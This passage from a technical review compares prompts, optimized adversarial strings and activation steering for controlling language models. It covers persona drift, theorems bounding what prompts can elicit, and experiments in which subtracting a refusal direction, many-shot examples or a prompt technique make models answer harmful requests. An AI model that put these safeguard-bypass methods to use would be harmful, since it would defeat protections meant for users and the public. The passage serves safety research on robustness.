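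Earlier turns still affect behaviour. In another test, Lu and colleagues asked Qwen 3 32B to play a role and answer an unrelated question, then sent it a harmful question. The second reply was harmful more often when the first was further from the model's default character. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, which accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation. Some of the rest came from the role itself, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the default but the demon gave more harmful answers.

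In the test, the changed behaviour lasted into a second turn, but the role instruction and the first reply were both still in the context. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) examined what happens between replies by holding a model near the assistant end of the axis while it wrote, but not while it processed the user's messages. During those messages, the activations were nearly the same as in a run without the intervention. The model seems to use the same axis to represent the user at that point, so its own persona does not stay active throughout.

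Something must then carry the persona to the next reply, and *Where is the Mind?* proposes that attention does this. A model stores vectors for every earlier token, which later tokens attend to, and the vectors stored during its own replies could bring the persona back. If this hypothesis is right, even the internal mechanism that makes a persona persist would depend on the context.

### Whether steering also persists through the context

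Zhu and Zhu tested how much steering is needed to sustain a behaviour. Their method, prefix steering, adds a vector only at the last token of the prompt and sometimes at the next few tokens, whereas steering is commonly thought of as adding the vector at every token for as long as the behaviour should continue.

The experiments used four models, Qwen3 with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 with 7 and 32 billion, and five tasks. Three tasks concerned safety, sentiment and politeness. The other two were maths problems in which the model had to write its final answer either inside a box or as plain text. Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the control that came from steering the whole reply and did less damage to the models' general abilities. Steering the whole reply still gave stronger control in some settings.

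The vector needn't have the same strength in both cases. To a first approximation, adding a vector with strength λ at many positions has the same effect on one attention unit as adding it at a single position j with strength

β = λ × (total attention weight on all the steered positions) / (attention weight on position j).

If the unit attends equally to 128 steered tokens and λ is 0.1, the single token needs a strength of 12.8. Zhu and Zhu found that, of the strengths they tried in an actual model, the one given by this formula produced the smallest mismatch. But a close match at one attention unit does not determine the best strength for controlling behaviour. They chose the strengths for their behavioural tests by trial, balancing control against the model's ability.

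In one example, they steered only the last token of a harmful request. The model wrote "Sorry" and continued with a refusal, with no further steering. The result on answer format is more surprising because the effect appeared only in the final answer, after the model had worked through the problem and long after the steering had stopped.

The effect could persist for two reasons. Later tokens may attend to the steered token's altered activations, which remain in the model's stored context, or the steering may change the first few words and the model may then continue from them. Zhu and Zhu say they cannot tell from their behavioural tests which is at work.

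The text already written could by itself explain most of why refusals persist, since in Qi and colleagues' test a supplied refusal was almost enough to stop even a base model from answering harmfully. The text is a less obvious explanation for the answer format, because the reasoning need not contain a boxed or unboxed answer until the end. A direct test would be to copy the opening of a steered reply into an unsteered copy of the model and let it continue. If the behaviour continued, the text would be enough to explain it. If it disappeared, the altered activations would have to be part of the explanation.

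To the extent that steering lasts because the model continues from text it wrote while steered, prompts can work the same way. Anyone who can place text in the model's reply can reproduce an opening that steering produced, and an optimized string may be able to force the model to write it. To the extent that steering lasts through altered activations, a prompt can also leave stored vectors, but only those that real tokens produce.

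This doesn't make continuous steering equivalent to a prompt. Steering at every token doesn't rely on the model attending to an early cue, so it has less reason to fade. Lu and colleagues used a related method, called activation capping, to stop drift. With v a vector of length 1 along the Assistant Axis, they replaced each activation h by

h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0),

where τ is the lowest projection they allowed. If τ is 5 and an activation's projection is 2, the formula adds 3 along the axis. If the projection is 7, it changes nothing. Applied at every token in several layers, capping cut harmful replies to prompts that assign a harmful persona by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on tests of ability. In a conversation with a simulated user in distress, it also kept Llama 3.3 70B from drifting toward the harmful replies that the uncapped model eventually gave.

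The evidence that steering persists across turns therefore comes from an intervention that continued throughout the conversation. Prefix steering was tested on single replies, and nobody seems to have checked whether steering one token still has an effect after ten rounds of conversation. Zhu and Zhu call for tests on longer texts and on tasks that need control at several stages.

### What is missing for optimized strings

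Optimized strings have worked on new requests and new system prompts, but these were the same kind as those used in the searches. The refund string overrode contrary instructions, but those all came before it.

The main experiments by Bhargava, Geiping, Gubri, Zou, Arditi, Ben-Tov and their colleagues stop at the model's response to the input that contains the adversarial string. None of these groups appears to have sent a second, unrelated message to see whether the effect was still there, or told the model after the string to go back to normal. They also don't seem to have measured whether a chosen behaviour weakens over a long reply.

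The results of such tests are hard to predict. Strings act mainly through the template tokens, which are new in each turn and separated from the string by a new user message, so the string's effect could fade quickly. Lu and colleagues' finding that the latest message matters most also suggests this. But the model's first reply stays in the context, and a model that has just complied with a harmful request may be more likely to comply again. To separate the string's effect from the reply's, the experiment would need a control that keeps the first reply but removes the string.

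An experimenter could also search for strings whose effects last. Geiping and colleagues write the model's input as text before the string, the string, and text after it, followed by the target. In their example, the text after the string is only the formatting that introduces the reply. The experimenter could instead put an entire unrelated exchange there and average the loss over many such exchanges. A judge model could score the later reply against a description, as in Li and colleagues' work, to avoid rewarding one fixed sentence again. If a string still produced the described behaviour after exchanges not used in the search, that would be far better evidence of a lasting disposition than any forced text.

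## What theorems say about the outputs and states prompts can reach

A theorem can cover every prompt, including those nobody has tried, whereas a failed search for a string that produces a lasting behaviour can't show that none exists. But a theorem needs assumptions about the model, and its conclusion may concern something a user never sees. Some theorems support the view that prompts can produce almost any behaviour, and others show that no prompt reproduces a steered model's internal state.

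### Drawing out a behaviour the model already has

The broadest claim for prompts comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They give each sentence a score on a chosen behaviour, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and describe a model by the average score of the sentences it writes. They then treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

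P = w·P₋ + (1 − w)·P₊

P is the probability the model gives to a whole text. P₋ is an ill-behaved source and P₊ is a well-behaved one. The weight w is the ill-behaved source's share before any prompt, so a model that almost never misbehaves has a tiny w.

A prompt changes the weights. If the text so far is much more typical of P₋ than of P₊, the model continues it mostly as P₋ would. After a prompt s, the odds in favour of P₋ are

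(w / (1 − w)) × (P₋(s) / P₊(s)).

The theorem assumes that w is greater than zero. It also assumes that P₋ and P₊ stay distinguishable: after any number of sentences drawn from P₋, the average KL divergence between their predictions for the next sentence is still above some fixed number β. Finally, the average score of P₋ must stay at or below a negative number γ, whatever prompt comes before it. Given all this, for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε. The number of sentences it needs is at most

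(1/β) × (log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4).

The proof builds the prompt from sentences drawn from P₋, each of which multiplies the odds by about *e* to the power β. Suppose, for example, that w is one in a billion and β is 5. Each sentence then multiplies the odds by about 148.

| Sentences in the prompt | Weight on the ill-behaved source |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000001% |
| 3 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 33% |
| 5 | 99% |

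With ε at 0.1, the formula gives 4.9 sentences. If the behaviour were a billion times rarer, it would give 9.0, because the length grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. Under these assumptions, an attacker needs only a few more sentences when training makes a behaviour much rarer without removing it.

Wolf and colleagues extend the result to three common safeguards. If the developer adds a prompt that encourages good behaviour, the attacker's prompt has to grow in proportion to the length of the developer's prompt. If the developer samples n replies and shows the best one, the attacker needs only about (log n)/β more sentences. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for P₊, so the attacker has to write enough to outweigh them.

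They also tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and drew prompts from that copy. As the prompts grew longer, the original model's predictions moved toward the copy's and its replies became disagreeable. Their fit to the data implied that this change takes a prompt of about three sentences, and a default prompt encouraging good behaviour delayed it by about one sentence.

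Wolf and colleagues summarize the theorem as covering any behaviour that has a finite probability, but a non-zero probability isn't enough. For example, a model might make a typing error in one sentence out of a thousand, at random and regardless of the earlier text. No prompt would then make errors more common. A source that always makes errors could have a weight of at most one in a thousand for one sentence, one in a million for two, and so on toward zero, so no fixed w works. The theorem covers behaviours that become more likely once they have appeared in the text. Personas and writing styles are probably like this, since writers in the training data tend to be consistent.

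The assumption about γ is also strong, because P₋ must keep misbehaving even after a prompt that asks it to stop, so much of the persistence is assumed. The conclusion covers only the next sentence, although Wolf and colleagues note that the unit could be a paragraph instead, with different values for w and β. The mixture does suggest that the behaviour would continue for a while, since each further sentence from P₋ is more evidence for P₋. But a user who types something typical of P₊ shifts the odds back toward P₊.

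The theorem applies only to behaviours that one of the model's sources already shows, which is its main gap for comparisons with steering. If a steering vector makes the model write in a way that none of those sources does, the theorem does not guarantee that any prompt could imitate it.

### Control over meaningful sentences

Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, start from control theory, as Bhargava and colleagues did. They consider only meaningful sentences, which they define as anything that results from cutting up, completing and combining text found on the internet. They call a model well trained if every sentence it produces with probability above a fixed threshold is meaningful. They call it controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting text makes the model produce that sentence almost surely within a finite number of steps.

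They also define a meaning as a set of sentences that a trained classifier treats as equivalent. Reaching a meaning requires only one sentence from the set, so a meaning is closer to a behaviour than an exact string is.

Soatto and colleagues conclude that chat models are controllable within the space of meanings. However, they assume the most important step instead of proving it: that every meaningful sentence can be reached from some input. Their theorems then connect this property to control over a conversation. If a user can control the last few tokens, then varying the earlier text must be able to produce every possible next token. Control is guaranteed if changing one particular token, with everything else fixed, can produce every possible next token, with a different choice for each.

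Real models probably don't satisfy this second condition. On Falcon-7b, Bhargava and colleagues reached fewer than half of the randomly drawn next tokens, even with prompts of up to ten tokens. They tried every one-token prompt, so no single added token produces any of the next tokens they failed to reach. Their test differs slightly from the condition because they added a token in front of the text instead of replacing one inside it. Still, requiring one token to control everything looks unrealistic.

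The restriction to meaningful text also excludes most optimized strings. Soatto and colleagues write that "if fed gibberish, the well-trained bot operates out of distribution", so they can't predict what it will reach. Bhargava and colleagues criticize this restriction because it makes the results hard to use in practice. Few people want gibberish outputs, so leaving them out does little harm, but leaving out gibberish inputs removes the evidence of how far prompts can push a model.

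### A limit for one attention layer

Bhargava and colleagues prove a limit that applies even to gibberish prompts. Their Self-Attention Control Theorem concerns whether k prompt tokens, placed before a fixed context, can make a single attention layer's output at the context's positions equal a chosen set of target vectors.

At each position, the layer takes a weighted average of vectors, called value vectors, one for each token. Suppose that the context alone would give a certain output at position i. Part of that output points along the target, and the rest is perpendicular to it. To reach the target, the prompt's contribution has to cancel the perpendicular part, and k tokens can contribute only so much. The target is unreachable if, at any position i,

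length of the perpendicular part > k × bᵢ, where bᵢ = (eᵃ / gᵢ) × σ × M.

The quantities in the bound are:

- M, the greatest length of any prompt token's vector.
- σ, the most by which the layer can lengthen a vector when it converts it into a value vector. The longest value vector that a prompt token can have is therefore σ × M.
- eᵃ, the largest weight that position i can give to one prompt token before the layer scales the weights to add up to 1. The exponent a depends on M, on the longest vector in the context, and on how much the layer can stretch the vectors that it compares when it sets the weights.
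- gᵢ, the total of these unscaled weights that position i gives to the context's own tokens.

The prompt can therefore contribute at most k × eᵃ × σ × M before scaling, and the context contributes gᵢ times its original output. Scaling divides both by the same number, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Suppose, for example, that the context alone gives (3, 4) and the target points along (1, 0). The part of the context's output perpendicular to the target has length 4. If bᵢ is 0.5, no prompt of seven tokens or fewer can reach the target. With eight tokens, the theorem no longer excludes the target, but it doesn't guarantee that some prompt reaches it.

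The bound applies to any prompt vectors of limited length, whether they come from text or are adjusted freely and match no real token. It grows in proportion to k, so it excludes fewer targets when the prompt is longer.

However, the theorem is far from a complete limit on language models. It assumes that the context's vectors are fixed, which is true in the first layer, but by the second the prompt has already changed them. Real models also add the attention output to the existing activation and pass the result through an MLP. Bhargava and colleagues leave the extension to whole transformer blocks as an open problem. The exponential could also make the bound too loose to exclude anything, since eᵃ is about 22,000 when a is 10. Finally, the target is a set of vectors, but users care about tokens, and many different vectors lead to the same next token.

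### Why no prompt reproduces a steered state

Mishra and colleagues study whole models instead of single layers. Their argument builds on a result from Nikolaou and colleagues, who showed that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last position.

That proof holds the two prompts fixed and lets the model's weights vary. Let h be the squared distance between the activations that the two prompts produce. If the model uses smooth functions, such as GELU, which is common in MLPs, then h is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that a power series gives its exact value near any point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. One setting of the weights at which the activations differ is therefore enough to prove that they differ for all weights outside a set with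 no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues construct such a setting by making an attention head copy information from the first token at which the prompts differ.

Developers start training from random weights, which have zero probability of landing on a set with no volume. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, can stretch and bend a region of possible weights, but it can't flatten a region with volume into one without any, so the result still holds after training. "Almost surely" refers to the random choice of starting weights. The result can fail, for example, if someone deliberately gives two vocabulary items the same vector, because swapping one for the other then changes nothing.

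Nikolaou and colleagues also tested whether different prompts produce identical activations in practice. They compared about 5 billion pairs from 100,000 prompts on several models and found no identical pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts' activations was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last.

Mishra and colleagues' argument then continues in four steps.

**Prompts can't produce every activation.** A model accepts prompts only up to some maximum length, so there are finitely many of them, and their activations are isolated points in a continuous space. Mishra and colleagues call everything in between "holes". Their argument mentions that prompts are countable, meaning that they can be listed one after another, but this alone wouldn't make the points isolated. Fractions are also countable, yet there is a fraction arbitrarily close to every number.

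The holes exist because text is discrete. According to Nikolaou and colleagues' summary, *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) proves that the building blocks of modern networks are almost always surjective, meaning that every possible output has an input that produces it. That result allows inputs to be any vectors, but a user can supply only the vectors that belong to tokens.

For a given model and prompt, adding a vector drawn from a continuous distribution to the prompt's activation has zero probability of producing another prompt's activation. The vector would have to equal the difference between the two activations exactly, and there are only finitely many such differences.

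**Steering with a difference of averages also almost surely misses every natural activation.** Steering vectors in practice are usually differences between the model's average activations on contrasting prompts. They depend on the same weights as the natural activations, so the previous step doesn't apply. Mishra and colleagues treat the vector as a real-analytic function of the weights, which makes the distance between the steered activation and any natural one real-analytic too. They then construct weights for which this distance isn't zero. By the same reasoning as for two prompts, an exact match has probability zero.

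This step needs assumptions about the contrasting prompts. Each set must contain at least two prompts, some prompt in one set must differ in length from some prompt in the other, and no position can have the same token in every prompt of a set. Mishra and colleagues say that all practical sets meet these conditions. The last condition, taken literally, fails for chat models, because the chat format puts the same marker tokens at the start of every prompt. The proof as written doesn't cover this case, but it looks repairable, since tokens common to both sets cancel when one average is subtracted from the other.

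**A match forced at one token almost surely fails at the next.** An attacker could guarantee a match at one position by setting the steering vector equal to the difference between two particular activations. But steering adds the same vector at the next position, which almost surely needs a different one. If the first position needs (1, 2) and the second needs (1, 2.3), no single vector provides both. Reproducing an entire steered run would therefore require a coincidence of probability zero at every later position.

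These theorems all concern adding a fixed vector. Arditi and colleagues instead removed the refusal direction, which subtracts a different amount from each activation. A similar argument would probably work there, because removal leaves each activation with a component of exactly zero along that direction, which natural activations almost never have.

### Unreachable states with reachable outputs

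The theorems hold for any nonzero steering vector, however short. Suppose someone steers a model with a vector a billionth of the usual length. Under greedy decoding, the most probable token is normally ahead of the second most probable by some margin, and a short enough vector can't close that margin at any step of a reply. The steered model then prints the same text as it would without steering. The original prompt therefore reproduces the text, but by the theorem, no prompt reproduces the steered state.

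The injectivity result gives an even simpler objection. Two different prompts almost surely produce different states, so "Please answer in German" can't reproduce the state that "Answer in German, please" produces. If an unreachable state meant an unreachable behaviour, no two prompts could produce the same behaviour. Prompts' failure to match a state exactly is therefore not specific to steered states.

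The same is true in the toy model with two-number activations, for a vector that does change the output. The steered state lies in a hole, but prompt Q makes token B exactly as probable as steering does.

Mishra and colleagues sometimes word their conclusion more broadly than the proof allows, as when they describe steered behaviour as something no real prompt exhibits. Elsewhere they write, more carefully, that some prompts may break a model's safeguards as successfully as steering does, by a different internal route. They are right to warn against drawing conclusions about chat users from steering attacks, but only because nobody has shown that the inference is valid. The theorem doesn't show that such a conclusion is false in any particular case.

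### Close matches and rounded numbers

Mishra and colleagues leave for later work the questions of how close a prompt can come to a steered activation and what happens when a computer rounds the numbers. Both questions matter because a near match might be good enough and real models run on rounded numbers.

Prompts that produce different activations in exact arithmetic can produce identical ones on a real computer. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, two sequences that differ only by a repeated last token produce final activations that grow arbitrarily close as the sequences get longer. Eventually the difference falls below the precision of the computer's arithmetic. The paper also reports measuring this collapse in Gemma 7B.

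Counting leads to the same conclusion for long prompts. An activation of 2,000 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can take about 10⁹⁶³³ values. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are more possible prompts than that once prompts reach about 2,140 tokens, so some of them must produce exactly the same activation at the last position. This doesn't contradict Nikolaou and colleagues' proof, which assumes exact arithmetic, and they list rounding as one way identical activations can arise. Their tests with weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits found none, but random sampling would be very unlikely to find any.

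Rounding also weakens the argument about holes. On a real computer, long prompts outnumber the possible activations at a single position, so counting can't show either that a steered activation lies in a hole or that some prompt produces it. A prompt that matched the activation at one position would still have to reproduce the 2,000 numbers at each of the others.

Nikolaou and colleagues also have a result about near matches. For a fixed beginning of a prompt, the gap is the smallest distance between the activations that any two different next tokens would produce. If the true token's activation is shifted by less than half the gap, the shifted activation is still closest to the true token's activation. With a gap of 1 and a shift of 0.4, every other token's activation is at least 0.6 away. Nikolaou and colleagues use this to recover prompts from noisy activations, but it also applies to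 a steering vector shorter than half the gap. Among prompts with the same beginning, the original prompt then has the activation closest to the steered one, and on its own that prompt produces the unsteered behaviour.

The distance between activations is a poor guide to behaviour. In Mishra and colleagues' experiments, the prompts with activations closest to the steered ones were nearly always the original requests, and they got ordinary replies. A prompt that imitates steering may have to produce an activation further away, but in a direction that the later layers treat in the same way.

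### What a theorem about approximate reach would need

A more useful theorem would compare replies. Let steered(x) be the probabilities of all possible replies of T tokens to an input x while a given vector is active. Let prompted(u, x) be the same probabilities when the string u accompanies x and nobody steers the model. A positive theorem would prove that some string u of at most k tokens satisfies

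distance(steered(x), prompted(u, x)) ≤ δ

for at least a share 1 − ε of the inputs x. A suitable distance is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any set of replies. If δ is 0.1, any yes-or-no test of the reply, such as whether it refuses, gives rates within ten percentage points of each other. A negative theorem would prove that every string of at most k tokens, including gibberish, misses the threshold on more than a share ε of the inputs.

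The statement has to fix the prompt u before the input x, so that one prompt serves every input, as one vector does. A theorem that no prompt can imitate the vector must also require the vector to change replies by more than δ on enough inputs, because otherwise an empty prompt would imitate it. This condition excludes a vector scaled down to a billionth of its length, to which the existing theorems apply.

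The length T matters because small differences add up. If the steered and prompted models' probabilities differ by 0.1% at each token, their complete 200-token replies can differ by up to 20%. A close match on the next token, which most searches measure, would therefore prove little about a long reply.

Wolf and colleagues' theorem suggests a way to show that prompts can imitate steering. As their prompt grows, the model's predictions approach those of P₋, with a KL divergence below log(1 + e^(log(1/w) − β × length)). If the steered model could serve as P₋, a long enough prompt could bring the unsteered model arbitrarily close to it. For this to work, the unsteered model must give every text at least w times the probability that the steered model gives it. Some positive w always exists for texts of limited length, because softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. But w could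 shrink quickly as texts get longer, which would require a longer prompt. Nobody seems to have measured w for a real steering vector.

A counting argument might show that prompts can't reproduce the effects of some steering vectors. Suppose a collection of steering vectors produces behaviours that are all more than 2δ apart on the same inputs. Each prompt can then be within δ of at most one of them, so if there are more behaviours than prompts, at least one behaviour is not within δ of any prompt. With ten-token prompts and a vocabulary of 32,000, this would take more than 10⁴⁵ distinguishable steered behaviours. That many may exist, since activations have thousands of dimensions, but the comparison is only of interest for vectors that leave the model coherent. Like the count of forced strings, such a proof would show that some steered behaviours are out of reach for short prompts without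 identifying any of them. A proof about a particular vector, such as the refusal direction, would have to use details of the trained model.

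## Experiments that set prompts and steering side by side

The theorems rule out an exact match between a prompted state and a steered one, but leave open how close a prompt can come and whether it can produce the same replies. Some experiments look for a prompt that reproduces steering's effect inside a model. Others use prompts and steering for the same task and compare the replies.

### Looking for the prompt behind a steered state

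Mishra and colleagues tested their proof on three small chat models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. They steered each model in two ways. Subtracting the refusal direction made it answer harmful requests, and adding a vector for an evil persona made it give ruthless answers to ordinary questions, such as how to get ahead in a career. They used ten prompts for each behaviour.

Their main test used Nikolaou and colleagues' method for working backwards from activations to text. Because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the activation at the first position depends only on the first token. The method runs every token in the vocabulary through the model, keeps the one that produces the given activation, then moves to the second position. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, recovering a 20-token prompt takes at most 2 million trials, although there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible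 prompts.

The method recovered the original prompts from natural activations. On steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt, because no token in the vocabulary produced an activation close to the steered one. A copy of Llama with weights rounded to 4 bits gave similar results, though the proof assumes exact arithmetic.

Mishra and colleagues then accepted the nearest token at each position instead of requiring a match. This usually recovered the original request, to which the model gave its ordinary reply. Larger steering coefficients did not lead to a different prompt.

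These results agree with the proof, but they are weak evidence about how closely other prompts can imitate steering. The method compares activations position by position, so it considers only prompts of the same length as the original. It would never try adding an instruction before the request, even one that imitated steering well, because that would move every later token to a new position. The search also settles each token before looking at the next, so it can miss an instruction whose meaning as a whole would imitate steering but whose first token isn't the one nearest the steered activation.

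The failure at the first token is even less informative about what a chat user can do. Chat formats normally open with a fixed marker, whose activation is the same whatever the user types. Adding a vector at every position changes that activation, so no user's prompt could have matched the changed activation.

To allow longer prompts, Mishra and colleagues put 1 to 64 worked examples before the test request, each pairing a harmful request with the steered model's answer. They then compared the steered model's activations on the test request and its steered reply with the unsteered model's activations on the same text when the examples came before it.

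Llama-3.2-1B often stopped refusing when given 32 or 64 examples. Yet its activations were closest to the steered ones with no examples, and they moved further away as examples were added. The distance hardly changed on Qwen and Gemma. Mishra and colleagues conclude that examples and steering overcome refusal through different internal mechanisms.

They measured refusal by phrase matching on ten requests. In one of the printed replies, after 64 examples, the model proposed a social media program to promote a secure network. The reply contains no refusal phrase, but it doesn't do what the request asked.

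### What distance can hide

The distance between two activations depends on differences in every direction, even those unrelated to the behaviour. Suppose the natural activation is (0, 0), steering moves it to (4, 0), and worked examples in the prompt move it to (3, 5). The examples have moved the activation three quarters as far along the steering direction as steering did, but its distance from the steered activation is √(1² + 5²), or about 5.1, compared with 4 without examples.

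Sixty-four examples change much besides the tendency to refuse, so the distance could grow even if the examples push strongly in the steering direction. To find out whether they do, Mishra and colleagues would have to measure movement along the refusal direction by itself, as Arditi and colleagues did for one optimized string.

Some of what a steering vector adds may also have no effect on the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from the approximation that, for small changes,

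change in output scores ≈ α × J × v,

where J is a matrix of derivatives that gives the change in each output score per unit change in each number of the activation. If some other vector v₀ satisfies J × v₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect. A prompt that imitates v + v₀ can therefore leave out v₀.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared two ways of extracting a steering vector from the same examples, for five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, so they often pointed in very different directions. Yet the trait scores the two vectors produced never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. Venkatesh and Kurapath take this as evidence that many different internal changes produce the same behaviour.

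The test is weaker evidence than the algebra because two vectors also look equivalent if neither has much effect. The pair at −0.54 pointed in partly opposite directions, so it is doubtful that both strongly affected the trait. But the algebra is enough for the comparison with prompts, because it shows why two states can be far apart without producing very different behaviour.

### Matching the steered text directly

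In further experiments that they describe as preliminary, Mishra and colleagues showed Llama-3.2-1B a steered reply and told it to copy the text. The model copied it word for word, but its activations at those tokens still differed from the steered ones. As in the toy model, different states produced the same output.

They also tried GEPA, a program that improves a written prompt through repeated trials. GEPA typically produced a prompt that included part of the steered reply and asked the model to continue in the same way. Llama-3.1-8B refused the optimized prompt they printed.

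Finally, they placed between 1 and 15 freely adjustable vectors, called soft prompts, before each request. No soft prompt reproduced the steered reply, and neither did the real tokens nearest to those vectors.

The failure of soft prompts is weak evidence about what inputs can do. The proof covers only real tokens, as Mishra and colleagues note, so it gives no reason to expect soft prompts to fail. Meyer and colleagues have used soft prompts to produce exact passages, and Akar has used them to produce answers in German. The soft prompts may have failed here because the steered replies were too long for 15 vectors to reproduce, or because the tuning stopped too soon.

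### One prompt and one vector against refusals

A prompt can overcome refusal without reproducing a steered state, so Mishra and colleagues also compared success rates. They applied the same simple prompt technique to each of 572 harmful requests and compared it with subtracting the refusal direction. They measured success as the share of replies without a standard refusal phrase.

| Model | No attack | Prompt | Steering |
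|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.559 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.498 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.477 | 0.774 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.161 | 0.960 | 0.980 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.397 | 0.981 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.038 | 0.928 | 0.990 |
| Llama-3-8B, adversarially trained | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.910 |

On the first six models, the prompt scored between 0.774 and 0.997, and steering scored between 0.980 and 1.000. Except on Gemma-3-1B, the prompt scored within about six percentage points of steering.

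The two columns may not cover the same requests. Steering scores of 0.910 and 0.980 are impossible with 572 requests. For example, 520 successes would give 0.909 and 521 would give 0.911. All seven steering scores are whole percentages, so they probably come from a set of 100. Differences of one or two points between the columns are therefore not evidence that either method works better.

Phrase matching is a second reason for caution, because it counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. Three of the models gave about half of their replies without such a phrase even when they were not attacked. One of Gemma-3-1B's printed replies to the prompt technique opened with a strong warning about the request, and it would still count as a success. Steering can also leave a reply too muddled to be useful. A content grader like the one Souly and colleagues built might lower the success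 rates in both columns, possibly by different amounts.

The last row is the best evidence of a gap between prompts and steering. Other researchers had retrained Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations during training so that the model learns to behave well anyway. This reduced the prompt's success from 0.928 to 0.000, but steering's only from 0.990 to 0.910. An evaluator who tried only steering would have concluded that the retrained model was almost as easy to attack as the original.

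This supports Mishra and colleagues' warning about steering attacks, but it doesn't show that no prompt would work. The prompting technique failed on all 572 requests, so its true success rate on similar requests is probably below about 0.5%. But it is only one technique, and nobody adapted it to the retrained model or searched for a better prompt there. In *Claudini*, better searches overcame training that had held off weaker ones.

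### Traits that a written prompt can ask for

Other researchers have compared steering to ordinary written instructions, mostly for behaviours that models are willing to adopt. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, did this for 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B. The written prompt was one sentence that assigned a role, followed by the question. For steering, they added a vector of the usual averaged kind at layer 15. GPT-4.1 rated how strongly each reply showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100.

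| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Written prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Familiar types, such as a pirate or a vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak explain the pattern by what each behaviour requires. A personality trait is a tendency that affects any answer, and adding a vector can strengthen it. To sound like Marie Curie, a model needs facts about her life and work. A prompt that contains her name brings up those facts, but a vector doesn't supply them if nothing in the context brings them up.

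Steering's two leads are small on average, but results vary widely within each group. Steering scored more than 60 points higher than prompting on hallucination (making things up) but less than two points higher on misaligned behaviour as a whole, so it must have scored lower than prompting on some other misaligned behaviours.

The steered replies were also less relevant and less coherent. Their relevance to the question averaged 44.0, compared with about 80 for prompting, and their coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88. Bas and Novak found that stronger steering at first increased a trait and then reduced it, while relevance and coherence fell throughout. The averages cover all trials, so if some trials used needlessly strong steering, the averages exaggerate the damage at the best strength. Bas and Novak also note that they steered only one layer, and that another might suit the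 roles that depend on knowledge.

A benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, builds the quality of the reply into the score. It uses 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and asks a model to work each one into its answers to unrelated instructions. A language model gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

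score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

and it is 0 if any of the three is 0. A fluent reply full of the concept that ignores the instruction therefore scores nothing. With 2 points for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, a reply scores 1.5.

For prompting, Wu and colleagues had another language model write a prompt for each concept, which they placed before every instruction. For steering, they used half of the ten instructions to choose the best strength for each concept and the other half to measure the score. Each method applied one fixed intervention per concept to several inputs, which makes the comparison between a universal prompt and a vector fair.

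Averaged over two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored 0.894. The best steering method, which Wu and colleagues developed, learns its vector by training on examples and scored 0.543. Vectors made from differences of averages, the usual kind, scored 0.239. Vectors from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations down into many features, scored 0.165. Prompting scored about 0.7 on the smaller model and about 1.07 on the larger one, but the best steering method did no better on the larger model. With every steering method, stronger steering made the model worse at following the instruction.

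Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark was unfair to sparse autoencoders. They chose features using labelled posts from question-and-answer websites and set each feature's strength separately. The features then came close to a standard fine-tuning method but still did not match prompting.

The prompting baseline can seem unfair, because developers train models to follow instructions. This is a reasonable complaint when judging steering as a technique. But that training is part of what lets prompts control a model, and anyone typing into a chat window benefits from it too. The advantage disappears for behaviours that developers have trained the model to withhold, which *AxBench* doesn't test.

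### Steering that imitates a prompt

Later work suggests that much of the gap came from how researchers usually steer. Heyman and Vandeputte measured how a prompt changes a model's activations by running the same reply through the model with and without the prompt and subtracting one set of activations from the other. When the prompt asked for sycophancy, the change was large at some tokens and nearly absent at others, whereas a fixed steering vector adds the same change at every token.

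They therefore let the strength depend on the activation h at each token:

steered activation = h + α × max(0, w · h + b) × z.

Here z is the steering vector, and w and b are learned parameters that determine where to steer. If w · h + b is −0.4 at one token and 1.5 at the next, the formula leaves the first unchanged and adds 1.5αz to the second. They collected replies in which a written prompt had produced the trait, then adjusted z, w and b to bring the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted ones. The strongest version did this at every layer.

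| Test | Written prompt | Averaged vector, one layer | Imitation, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AxBench* concepts, Gemma-2-2B | 0.731 | 0.178 | 0.871 |
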